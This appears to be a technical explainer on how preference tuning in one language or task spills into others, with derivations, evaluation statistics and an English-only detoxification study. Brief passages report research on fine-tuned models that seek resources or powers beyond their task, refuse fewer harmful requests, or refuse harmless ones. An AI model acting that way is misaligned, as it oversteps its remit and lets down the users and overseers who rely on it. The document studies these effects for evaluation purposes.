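# Side Effects of Narrow Preference Tuning on Other Languages and Tasks

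## How preference tuning works and why its effects spread

Preference tuning trains a language model to favour some answers over others. The developer supplies either pairs of answers, with one marked as better, or a reward that scores each answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the better ones. Developers use it to make models more helpful, more polite or less abusive. The effects often extend beyond the training data. Li, Yong and Bach (2024) tuned multilingual models on English pairs alone in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, and the models' output became less toxic across 17 languages, including Korean, where the drop was among the smallest.

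Preference tuning in one language can make a model less toxic in another, such as Korean. The same mechanism can also make the model worse in a language or task that the developer never checked. The explanation depends on what the training adjusts.

### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The model, with weights $\theta$, gives each possible answer $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Before tuning starts, the developer saves a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

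The older way of using such pairs has two stages. The developer first fits a separate reward model $r(x, y)$ to the pairs, assuming, as in the Bradley–Terry model, that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to raise the expected reward of the language model's answers, minus a penalty equal to a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model.

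Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. For any given reward, the best model under that penalty has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm yields the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

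$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{D} \log \sigma\big( \hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) \big)$$

$D$ is the set of training pairs and $N$ is their number, so the loss is an average over the pairs. The implicit reward of an answer, written $\hat r(y)$ in the loss, is $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. It is positive if tuning has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. Anyone with access to both models can compute it for any prompt and answer, including ones far from the training data. The preference margin $m$ is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, divided by $\beta$. It measures how far tuning has shifted the log odds towards the chosen answer.

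At the start the two models are identical, so every margin is zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Li and colleagues used, the implicit rewards are about +0.069 and −0.069, and the loss falls to 0.626. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer became half as likely and the rejected answer an eighth as likely, because it depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

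The constant $\beta$ scales how much a shift in probability changes the reward. With a large $\beta$, a small shift produces a big difference in reward, so the pressure on that pair fades early and the model stays close to the reference. A small $\beta$ lets the model move further, but $\beta$ does not cap the movement. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, show that on clean data the DPO margin grows without limit, roughly with the logarithm of training time. In one of their runs, it reached 1,540 after 2,000 steps. Under IPO, a related method whose squared loss targets a fixed margin, it hovered around the predicted value of 5. Wrong labels do bound the DPO margin, and flipping 5% of the preferences cut its final value from 1,041 to 114.

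### Neighbouring methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers and uses no rejected ones. It makes an unwanted answer less likely only indirectly, because the probabilities of all answers must sum to one. In a simplified model with two possible answers, Xu and colleagues find that this indirect effect shrinks with the square of the unwanted answer's probability, whereas DPO's effect shrinks in proportion to the probability itself. DPO therefore keeps lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer when SFT would barely change it.

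In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it generates during training (on-policy data). A reward model may score them, or a second language model may grade them against a written rubric. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for instance, the model produces several answers to one prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

These differences matter for side effects. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained language models to show more of each of 24 traits, once with SFT on 50 demonstrations and once with GRPO on a judge's score for the trait, and measured how the other traits changed. The side effects of SFT on one model had a rank correlation of 0.71 with those of SFT on other models, but only 0.42 with those of GRPO on the same model. The side effects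 therefore depended more on the method than on the model, at least among the three models they tried. They did not test DPO, so its side effects could differ from both.

### Why the change does not stay put

The DPO loss is computed only on the training prompts. If these are all in English, no term in the loss penalises changes in how the model responds to Korean prompts. The KL penalty from which the loss derives doesn't penalise them either, because it is also an average over the training prompts.

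This would be harmless if the model were a table with a separate adjustable number for every combination of prompt and answer. Training on an English prompt would then leave the Korean entries unchanged. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that the derivation of DPO assumes such a table, and that real models have far fewer weights than the table would have entries. Their smallest counterexample has one prompt, a single weight $\theta$, and three answers, A, B and C, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. B is the best answer and C the worst, but nearly all of the training pairs compare A with C. Those pairs, correctly labelled, push $\theta$ up. A higher $\theta$ makes B less likely, so the tuned model favours A over the better answer B, and the expected reward is lower than before training.

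One might hope that training fewer weights would contain the damage. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheaper. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that a layer with input $h$ computes

$$W_0 h + B A h$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. When $r = 4$, adapting a square matrix with 12,288 rows means training about 98,000 numbers instead of 151 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first, and the developer can later merge it into $W_0$ or subtract it again. But the product $BA$ multiplies every input that reaches the layer, whatever its language or task, so training few weights does not limit the adapter to few prompts.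 Li and colleagues tuned their larger models with adapters that left under 2% of the weights trainable, and English-only tuning still lowered these models' toxicity in other languages, though by less than full tuning did in smaller models.

### The effect of one training step

How much a step on one prompt moves another follows from a short calculation. Let $m_i$ be the margin on the training pair and $\nabla m_i$ its gradient, the direction in which a change of weights raises $m_i$ fastest. A plain gradient step on the DPO loss with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

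$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, \beta\, \sigma(-\beta m_i)\, \nabla m_i$$

For a small step, the margin $m_j$ on any other pair changes by approximately its own gradient times that movement:

$$\Delta m_j \approx \eta\, \beta\, \sigma(-\beta m_i)\; \nabla m_j \cdot \nabla m_i$$

The factors in front are positive and do not depend on the other pair, which matters only through the inner product of the two gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, the preference carries over to the other pair. If they are at right angles, the other pair's margin does not change, and if they point in opposing directions, it falls. Xu and colleagues derive the same rule for a whole training set, where the contributions of all the pairs add up. Some developers use the same inner product to filter training data.

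As a toy example, suppose a model has two weights and each margin is a linear function of them, so that its gradient is a fixed list of two features. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) works out DPO for a linear model like this, where each step follows the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected answers, and the sigmoid factor starts at $\sigma(0) = 1/2$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 2 (far too high for a real model), the multiplier is 0.1. The English training prompt has features (1, 0.5), so the weights move by (0.1, 0.05).

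| Prompt | Features | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| English (training) | (1, 0.5) | 0.1 + 0.025 = +0.125 |
| Spanish | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 + 0.03 = +0.11 |
| Korean | (0.2, −0.4) | 0.02 − 0.02 = 0 |
| Another task | (−0.5, 0.2) | −0.05 + 0.01 = −0.04 |

The features are invented, and Korean stands still here only because of the numbers picked for it.

Real models show this pattern. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect that a training step on one example has on another into three parts: the push that the loss exerts on the training example, the similarity of the two examples as measured by their gradients, and a correction that keeps the probabilities summing to one. They then ran SFT and DPO on models of up to 2.8 billion weights and tracked answers that were not in the training data. Under DPO, rephrased versions of the rejected answers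 lost probability faster than rephrased versions of the chosen ones. Training affected these rephrased answers only through their resemblance to the training pairs. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends the analysis to GRPO. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the analysis to study models that refuse harmless requests, but follows only the first token (a word or piece of a word) of each reply because the computation is heavy.

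### Where the rule breaks down

In the toy case the gradients never change, so a thousand steps would still carry 88% of the English gain over to Spanish. In a neural network the gradients change as the weights move, and even one step can be too large to raise the margin on the pair it trains on. *Can Molecular Foundation Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which applies preference tuning to models of molecules, shows that a step will raise this margin if the learning rate is below a limit that shrinks as the margin's curvature grows. There is no similar guarantee that the step will raise the margin on other pairs.

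The optimizer also influences these effects. Most developers use Adam, which rescales the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Xu and colleagues show that this rescaling cannot reverse the sign of a pair's effect on its own margin, but it can reverse the sign of its effect on another pair's margin. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount. In the toy case, the weights might move by (0.1, 0.1), and the Korean margin would then fall by 0.02 instead of staying level.

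The mixture of influences also shifts over a long run, because the factor $\sigma(-\beta m_i)$ shrinks towards zero once the model has learned a pair, so later updates come mainly from the hard pairs. Ren and Sutherland also describe a "squeezing effect" in long DPO runs on answers that the model did not write itself. Lowering the probability of an already improbable answer moves probability towards whatever the model already considered most likely, and nearly everything else becomes less likely, including the chosen answers. In one run, the log probability of the model's top word-by-word choices rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes the effect to updates that grow quickly along directions of high curvature.

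Under the one-step rule, training on trait A should move trait B about as much as training on B moves A, because an inner product is the same in either order. Hunter and colleagues tried to forecast each side effect from the effect in the reverse direction. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual side effects under GRPO and only 0.18 under SFT. This is a rough check that does not refute the rule, because they used a judge's ratings rather than margins and each run took many steps. It suggests that the rule is more useful for explaining why effects spread than for forecasting where a full run will end.

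### Spillover, transfer, regression and drift

The target behaviour is what the training is meant to change, in a stated language and task. In the toy case, it is the preference on English prompts. Spillover is any other change the training causes, good or bad, so the Spanish rise and the fall on the other task both count.

Transfer is spillover in which the trained preference appears in another language or task, as with the Spanish gain of 0.11. Regression is spillover that makes the model worse at something it did before. The fall of 0.04 is a regression if the chosen answer on that task is the better one. If the pair had rewarded padding, the same fall would be an improvement.

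Drift is the change that further training causes regardless of which behaviour it targets. Suppose the developer instead tunes a fresh copy of the toy model for shorter answers, on a prompt with features (0.8, 0). The weights move by (0.08, 0), and the margin on the other task again falls by 0.04. If the margin also fell for many other unrelated targets, the cause would be training itself rather than the particular preference. Researchers cannot distinguish drift from the effect of the preference with a single run. Hunter and colleagues could estimate drift because they had trained the same models towards many traits and could average the results.

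Whether a spillover is welcome depends on the scope the developer intended. A developer who wants a chatbot to stop insulting people wants that preference to reach every language its users speak, so for them the zero in the Korean row is a failure. A bank that tunes its German help desk towards formal address may be unhappy to find the same formality in its English advertising, even though the margins could look just like those for Spanish above. The developer therefore has to write down before the run where the preference should carry over and where it should not, because afterwards it is too easy to claim that any result was intended.

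## What to measure before and after training

Once the developer has written down where the preference should and should not carry over, tests can show whether training had that result. The first four of the procedure's seven steps come before training so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the results.

1. Write down the target behaviour and the languages and tasks it should reach.
2. List the languages, tasks and traits that should stay as they are.
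3. Run the reference model on test items for all of these and save its answers.
4. Set the largest acceptable loss for each test.
5. Train.
6. Run the tuned model on the same items with the same settings.
7. Compare the two sets of answers item by item.

### Choosing the tests and saving the baseline

Off-target tests should cover traits with no obvious link to the training data. In *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on coding examples improved a model's Python but also raised its score on StereoSet, a test of stereotyped associations. A general exam would not have detected that increase. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) warns that MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, does not detect toxicity and deception that arise in fine-tuning. It also helps to use tests that vary in how closely they relate to the target. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency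 in LLMs*, Manev (2026) used separate tests for targeted facts, ordinary facts and wider cultural choices.

Refusals and coherence need their own scores, because a model that refuses everything produces no toxic text. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) track both, along with capability and eight kinds of misbehaviour, to study how narrow SFT makes models misbehave on unrelated prompts. They first remove every test item from the same subject area as the training data, since those items would measure the training target rather than its side effects. If fewer than 100 items remain for a behaviour, they drop that behaviour because its score would be too noisy.

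The baseline should contain the full text of each answer, an item identifier, the exact model version and all settings. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had 5,000 outcomes per condition but had not linked them across conditions, so paired tests were impossible. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) compared a commercial model's answers over time but had no record of which model version the provider had served for the early answers. The only evidence that they came from GPT-4.1 is the collection code.

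Whether a model reasons before answering can affect how much of a change a test detects. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used SFT to train a model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and then tested whether the model would seek resources or powers that its task did not require. It gave the aligned answer less often than a model trained on correct advice, by 1.2 points with reasoning on and 30.4 points with reasoning off. A developer whose users can change that setting has to test both. Kaplan also found that an unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which is a good reason to rerun the reference model alongside the tuned one.

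### Comparing item by item

Suppose every answer is either right or wrong. Each item then falls into one of four groups:

| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | $a$ | $c$ |
| Wrong before | $b$ | $d$ |

Of $n$ test items, $a$ are answered correctly both before and after training, $b$ change from wrong to right, and $c$ change from right to wrong. Accuracy is $(a+c)/n$ before training and $(a+b)/n$ after it, so the change is $(b-c)/n$. McNemar's test uses only $b$ and $c$, because items that stayed right or stayed wrong don't affect the change.

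If training has no real effect on accuracy, an item that changes is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The number of improvements $b$ then has a mean of $(b+c)/2$ and a variance of $(b+c)/4$. Since $b - c$ equals $2b - (b+c)$, it has a mean of zero and a variance of $b+c$. Dividing by the standard deviation and squaring gives

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

When enough items have changed, this statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time if there is no real effect.

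If a model improves on 40 items of a 788-item benchmark and worsens on 70, accuracy falls by 30/788, or 3.8 points, and the test statistic is 900/110 = 8.2. Chance alone would produce a value this large about 4 times in 1,000, so the loss is probably real. The developer would have missed it if the two runs had used separate sets of 788 items. With a starting accuracy of 80%, the standard error would have been about 2.1 points instead of 1.3, and a 3.8-point loss would have fallen just short of significance. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) apply the paired test to compressed models and estimate that ignoring the pairing typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

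The approximation is rough when counts are small. The standard continuity correction replaces the numerator with $(|b-c|-1)^2$, which lowers the statistic above to 841/110 = 7.6. The exact binomial test adds up the probabilities of all splits at least as uneven as the one observed. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, checked both methods in 9,595 scenarios and found them cautious, with false positive rates of only about 2% at a 5% significance level. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value.

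The choice between versions of McNemar's test can affect the p-value. In *BanglishDepYT* (2026), extra pretraining of a model that detects depression in Bengali posts corrected 17 of 150 answers and made 9 correct ones wrong. The reported p-value of 0.170 matches the version with continuity correction, while the mid-p version gives 0.12. Neither is significant, but for a developer looking for harm, the more cautious version is also more likely to miss real losses.

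### Why a non-significant result does not establish safety

Now suppose that a test has 500 items, of which 12 improve and 17 worsen. The net loss is 1 point and McNemar's statistic is 25/29 = 0.86, far from significant. The standard error of the change is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

which here is 1.08 points. The 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −3.1 to +1.1. If the developer had set the largest acceptable loss at 2 points, this result would not rule out a larger one. The test was simply too small.

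With ten times as many items and the same proportions, the statistic would be 8.6 and the interval −1.7 to −0.3. The loss would then be statistically significant but still within the limit. *NOLLI* (2026) reports a real case of this on paired English and Korean puzzles. Four models had significant differences on McNemar's test, but none exceeded 4.8 points, which is within the paper's 10-point margin. That margin is wide, and a developer who needs near-equal performance in Korean might not accept it.

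To show that a loss is acceptably small, the developer has to test against the limit itself. At the usual 5% level, the lower end of a 90% interval must lie above it. In the 500-item case that lower end is −2.8, so the model fails a 2-point limit. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for planning the number of items:

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\, p_d}{m^2}$$

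Here $m$ is the limit and $p_d$ is the share of items that change in either direction. If the limit applies only to losses, this number of items gives an 80% chance of passing when training changes nothing on average. With 5.8% of items changing, as in the example, a 2-point limit needs about 900 items. If the true loss is 1 point, it needs about 3,600, because the loss is then only 1 point below the limit. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none had declared a limit in advance.

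Some developers will have no principled way to choose a limit. They can instead report the tightest margin that their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For the 500-item test, that would be a loss of 2.8 points. Readers can then apply their own standard, but this figure doesn't replace a limit set before training.

These calculations assume that the items are independent. If a developer translates 100 questions into six languages, one badly worded question can affect six answers, so the test provides less information than 600 separate questions would. *M-GATE* (2026) pools such translations as if they were independent and acknowledges that this is a simplification. For questions asked in six wordings, Kaplan has a better method, which draws whole questions at random, keeps all versions of each question together, and computes the interval from many such draws.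 This also works for translations.

### Signed change, absolute change and averages

Gains and losses can cancel in a signed average. Suppose a test scores 100 answers from 0 to 1, and after training ten scores rise by 0.2 and ten fall by 0.2. The mean change is 0, but the mean absolute change is 20 × 0.2/100 = 0.04. For right-or-wrong items, the signed change is $(b-c)/n$ and the absolute change is $(b+c)/n$. In the 788-item case these are −3.8% and 14%.

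Singh compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 pairings of model and task. The typical share of items that changed was about five times the typical change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 pairings with identical accuracy, the two models got different items right.

Absolute change can never be negative, so noise alone makes it positive. Kübler and colleagues ran an unchanged Llama model twice and found that 1.3% of items flipped. Changes to hardware or serving software that should have made no difference flipped up to 2.8%. A developer should therefore compare the absolute change after training with that between two runs of the reference model.

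Gains in one group of items can also cancel losses in another. If accuracy rises by 2 points on 900 English questions and falls by 10 points on 100 Korean ones, the overall score rises by 0.8 points. Averaging over contexts can hide losses in the same way. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used DPO to reduce gender bias, and total scores for physical appearance rose while scores on the ambiguous questions in that category fell. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that a score averaged over seven traits did not change, although aligned answers about self-interest had fallen by about 18 points. The developer should compute results for each language and context before averaging.

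Splitting the results into more tests produces more false alarms. With 40 languages, each tested at the 5% level, about two would show a significant change even if training had done nothing. Kübler and colleagues suggest three ways to combine the results. Pooling all the changed items works best when a loss is spread across many tests. When only one test may be affected, they take the largest standardised loss and calculate how often chance would produce one as large among that many tests. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of the separate tests, is a compromise between the two.

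### Separating the preference from drift

Drift, rather than the preference, may have caused a significant change. Hunter and colleagues estimated drift by training towards many traits, which few developers can afford. A cheaper control is to train a comparison model from the same reference model, with the same number of examples and the same settings, but on unrelated data. The difference between the two tuned models is a better estimate of the preference's effect.

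In Kaplan's study, one unmodified model refused 87.1% of harmful requests. It refused 78.6% after SFT on correct medical advice and 62.3% after SFT on harmful advice. Without this control, the whole drop of about 25 points would seem to come from the harmful advice, although training on correct advice also lowered refusals by 8.5 points. (With only 35 requests, the 8.5 points could be noise.) For 12 of their 13 training sets, Domingues and colleagues use a more closely matched control, with the same prompts but harmless answers. This removes the effect of the prompts as well as that of training in general. Both studies used SFT. For DPO, the control also needs preference pairs, and the chosen and rejected answers should differ in something unrelated to the target.

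Training should also be repeated with several random seeds, which change things like the order of the examples. Kaplan repeated three of the fine-tuning runs with a second seed, and the results agreed within their intervals. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so their figures for a single model could partly reflect an unusual run. However, more seeds cannot make up for too few test items. *BanglishDepYT* reports a gain that was stable across seeds, but notes that this does not show the gain would hold on new data.

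A model's answers vary even without retraining. Kaplan asked each model every question twice, and the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The smallest change a test can detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. For Kaplan's 30 self-interest questions, each in six wordings, that was about 3 points when the model was already near the top of the scale and 6.5 to 11 points otherwise. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

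### Irrelevant details as a noise level: the fact-checking audit

Another way to measure drift is to vary details that should not affect an answer. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) used this method to test whether post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant, makes models doubt people with lower-status jobs. They took political claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, attached invented profiles of the people posting them, and asked each model whether the claim was true. The profiles varied the poster's job and other traits, including favourite colour, star sign, season and pet.

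For each answer, the researchers divided the probability of "False" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". They converted the result to a score on the probit scale, where a difference of 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points when the probability is near one half. The job gap is the score for service and manual workers minus the score for accountants, executives and physicians. The quantity of interest, $\Delta$, is the job gap after post-training minus the job gap before it.

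To estimate drift, they calculated the same kind of change for twelve contrasts between irrelevant details, such as two colours against two others. Some of that movement is sampling error, so they subtracted it:

$$\sigma_{\text{drift}}^2 = \max\left(0,\; \overline{\Delta_{\text{split}}^2} - \overline{\text{SE}_{\text{split}}^2}\right)$$

The bars denote averages over the twelve contrasts. A job effect counted only if $\Delta - 1.96\sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \sigma_{\text{drift}}^2}$ was above zero. This was a demanding standard for such small effects, because in earlier runs training had changed the reaction to a favourite-colour emoji by up to 0.029, as much as the job effects.

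The main comparison covered six model families, 1,792 claims and 30,466 prompts per model version. Doubt about lower-status posters rose beyond drift in Tülu-3 70B, by 0.021 (interval 0.007 to 0.036), and in OLMo-2 32B, by 0.023 (interval 0.002 to 0.044). These two models share much of their post-training recipe. Meta's post-training of the base model used for Tülu-3 70B changed this doubt by −0.002, so the recipe seems to be responsible rather than the base model.

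The evidence is stronger for Tülu-3 70B. Its effect also appeared when the profile was a list of labelled facts, while OLMo-2's disappeared (0.001). OLMo-2's effect recurred in three runs, though, two of them on separate sets of claims. Both effects are under one percentage point, and only about 2% of OLMo-2's paired verdicts depended on the poster's job. The claims were in English and mostly about the United States. None of the seven commercial models tested in October 2026 gave more doubtful verdicts to lower-status posters.

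Most of the change came from SFT rather than preference tuning. In Tülu-3 70B, the change was 0.012 after SFT, 0.016 after DPO and 0.021 in the final model. When OLMo-2 was tested at each stage on 400 new claims, the base model was slightly lenient towards lower-status posters (−0.009). SFT reversed this to +0.010, and the final figure was +0.014. The job could be identified almost perfectly from the model's internal activations at every stage, so training had changed how the model used that information.

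The audit also shows how tests fail unnoticed. A model counted as usable only if it put at least half its probability on the two answer words, could tell true claims from false ones, and was more doubtful of a poster with two earlier posts rated false. Of the eleven model families and sizes that AlDahoul and Zaki tried, five failed at least one of these checks. Rescaling the baseline to allow for the trained model's better judgement caused another error, giving one smaller model an apparent job effect of 0.069 when the raw change was 0.011.

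A developer can use the method by adding irrelevant details to test prompts and measuring how far training shifts the model's reaction to them. This assumes that the model's reactions to relevant and irrelevant details drift by similar amounts. Jobs carry more associations than pets, so the true noise level for jobs may be higher.

### Measurement errors across languages

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers, and classifiers to score text for toxicity. If a judge's biases stay the same, a before-and-after comparison removes only part of their effect, though Kaplan argues that they cancel. Suppose a classifier flags a share $s$ of toxic answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones. If the true toxic share is $t$, the measured share is $f + (s-f)t$. Subtracting one measurement from the other cancels the constant $f$, but the factor $s-f$ still shrinks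 the measured change.

Suppose toxicity falls from 30% to 10% in both English and Korean. If the English classifier catches 90% of toxic outputs ($s = 0.9$) and wrongly flags 5% of non-toxic ones ($f = 0.05$), the measured drop is 17 points. If the Korean classifier has $s = 0.5$ and $f = 0.2$, the measured drop is only 6 points. The training carried over equally well, but its effect looks much weaker in Korean. A smaller measured drop in one language, like the one Li and colleagues found in Korean, is hard to interpret without knowing the classifier's error rates in that language.

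Researchers often don't check those error rates. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used model judges. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but some did so only in English, where the check is least needed. One surveyed paper found agreement of only about 0.3 across 25 languages, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Another found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did, especially in languages with less training data.

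A judge's verdict can also change when only the language changes. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, showed four judges the same 419 pairs of answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. Between 10.7 and 14.4% of verdicts differed from those in English, and all four judges were most accurate in English. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, generated customer-support dialogues with identical settings in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, and found that judges did not rank models consistently across the three. Some of the inconsistency may come from the dialogues, because identical settings don't guarantee equally good text. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends validating both the judge and its prompt in each language. Fluent speakers should label a sample of answers from before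 and after training, without knowing which is which.

Translation can invalidate a test item if the translator corrects the mistake in a wrong answer, because the label marking that answer as worse no longer holds. Yin told the translating model to preserve every error, then checked automatically for empty fields, severe shortening and altered numbers. The checks flagged 19 of the 419 items, and with those removed, 9.1 to 13.8% of verdicts still flipped. These checks cannot detect whether a translator has repaired a faulty argument, so a bilingual reader still has to check for that.

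The tuned model may also answer in the wrong language. If it starts replying to Korean prompts in English, a Korean toxicity classifier may flag fewer answers only because it misses insults in English. The share of answers in the requested language should be measured separately. The survey of model judges also recommends chrF, which compares short runs of characters with a reference answer, to catch text in the wrong variety of a language.

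Finally, a model may seem to behave better when it has only learned the answer format. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are unreadable before training and 20 after it, and the model gets 80% of the readable ones right both times. If unreadable answers count as wrong, accuracy rises from 72% to 78.4% even though the model's judgement hasn't improved. In the gender-bias study, Mistral 7B's share of valid answers rose along with its accuracy. The developer should report the share of valid answers separately and also compare accuracy on the items that received readable answers both before and after training.

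Changing the scoring script can have a similar effect. Singh changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and the measured accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If the script changes between the two runs, the developer has to rescore the saved baseline answers with the new version.

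## Training in English only: effects in other languages

Most preference data is in English, so developers often tune a model in English and hope the preference carries over to all the model's other languages. How well it carries over depends on the behaviour, the language and the training method. The first clear success was with toxic text.

### The detoxification study

Li and colleagues used DPO to make six models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, favour harmless continuations over toxic ones. They trained on 24,576 English prompts, each with one continuation of each kind, and used no preference pairs in other languages.

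The test prompts came from RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 prompts designed to draw out toxic text, with professional translations and versions written for particular cultures. The model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, scored them from 0 to 1. The main measure is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5. This measure can be high even when toxic output is rare. If all prompts were equally likely to produce toxic text, a rate of 46.8% would mean that only about 2.5% of individual continuations were toxic. The table gives averages over 17 languages before and after tuning.

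| Model | Weights trained | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | all | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.7 → 23.7 | 0.825 → 0.807 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | all | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.6 → 25.4 | 0.816 → 0.819 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | adapter | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.1 → 21.6 | 0.810 → 0.812 |
| Llama 2 7B | adapter | 55.5% → 21.4% | 14.3 → 17.0 | 0.801 → 0.756 |
| Llama 3 8B | adapter | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.3 → 19.9 | 0.803 → 0.743 |
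| Aya-23 8B | adapter | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.8 → 18.3 | 0.781 → 0.660 |

Toxicity fell in every model, including the two Llama models, whose original training data was mostly English. It fell less in the four larger models, but size is probably not the only reason. BLOOM 1.7B also stayed more toxic when Li and colleagues tuned it with an adapter than when they fully tuned it for the same number of steps.

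Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is to a separate language model, rose by 13 to 37%. Lower values usually mean more fluent writing, but some of the increase may come from the test rather than worse writing, because around 40% of the prompts contain toxic words and a polite continuation of an insult is less natural than another insult. Li and colleagues also trained mGPT at five learning rates. Higher rates removed more toxicity but raised perplexity further.

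The continuations became less varied mainly in the Llama and Aya models. In Aya-23, the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.781 to 0.660, while in the BLOOM models it barely changed.

The check for lost abilities covered only one model, BLOOM 7.1B, on three multiple-choice benchmarks in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese. Scores changed by between −0.07 and +0.68 points. Multilingual MMLU could hardly have detected a loss, because the model scored only 27 to 29% on it before tuning, and guessing among four options gives 25%. Scores on the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag had more room to fall in Vietnamese and Chinese, at 47 and 50%, and did not. These results are still only weak evidence that Aya-23 and Llama 3, whose writing changed more than BLOOM's in other respects, kept their abilities.

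### Neurons shared between languages

To find out why English pairs affected other languages, Li and colleagues examined the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in mGPT. Each layer of the network contains one. It takes the vector $x$ that represents the text so far and computes an addition to it:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j g(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

Each term in the sum is one neuron. Its key vector $k_j$ determines which inputs activate it, and when active it adds its value vector $v_j$ to the sum. The function $g$ passes positive inputs through and maps negative ones to nearly zero. Multiplying a value vector by the model's output matrix shows which words the neuron makes more likely.

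The researchers trained a linear classifier to separate toxic from harmless English comments using the model's internal vectors. They then ranked all 196,608 value vectors by their similarity to the classifier's toxic direction and took the top 100. Of these, they kept the 36 whose neurons were active, on average, while the model continued toxic English prompts.

Although the selection used only English, several of the neurons promote words with related meanings in many languages. One raises the probability of sexual terms in English, Malay, Arabic and Russian. To test whether such neurons cause toxic text, the researchers changed their activations directly. When they raised the activations of four neurons tied to sexual content, the model continued the harmless opening "I want to" with explicit text in English, and did the same with equivalent openings in Chinese, French and Spanish. Lowering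 the activations of all 36 neurons cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. After English DPO, these neurons were less active in every language.

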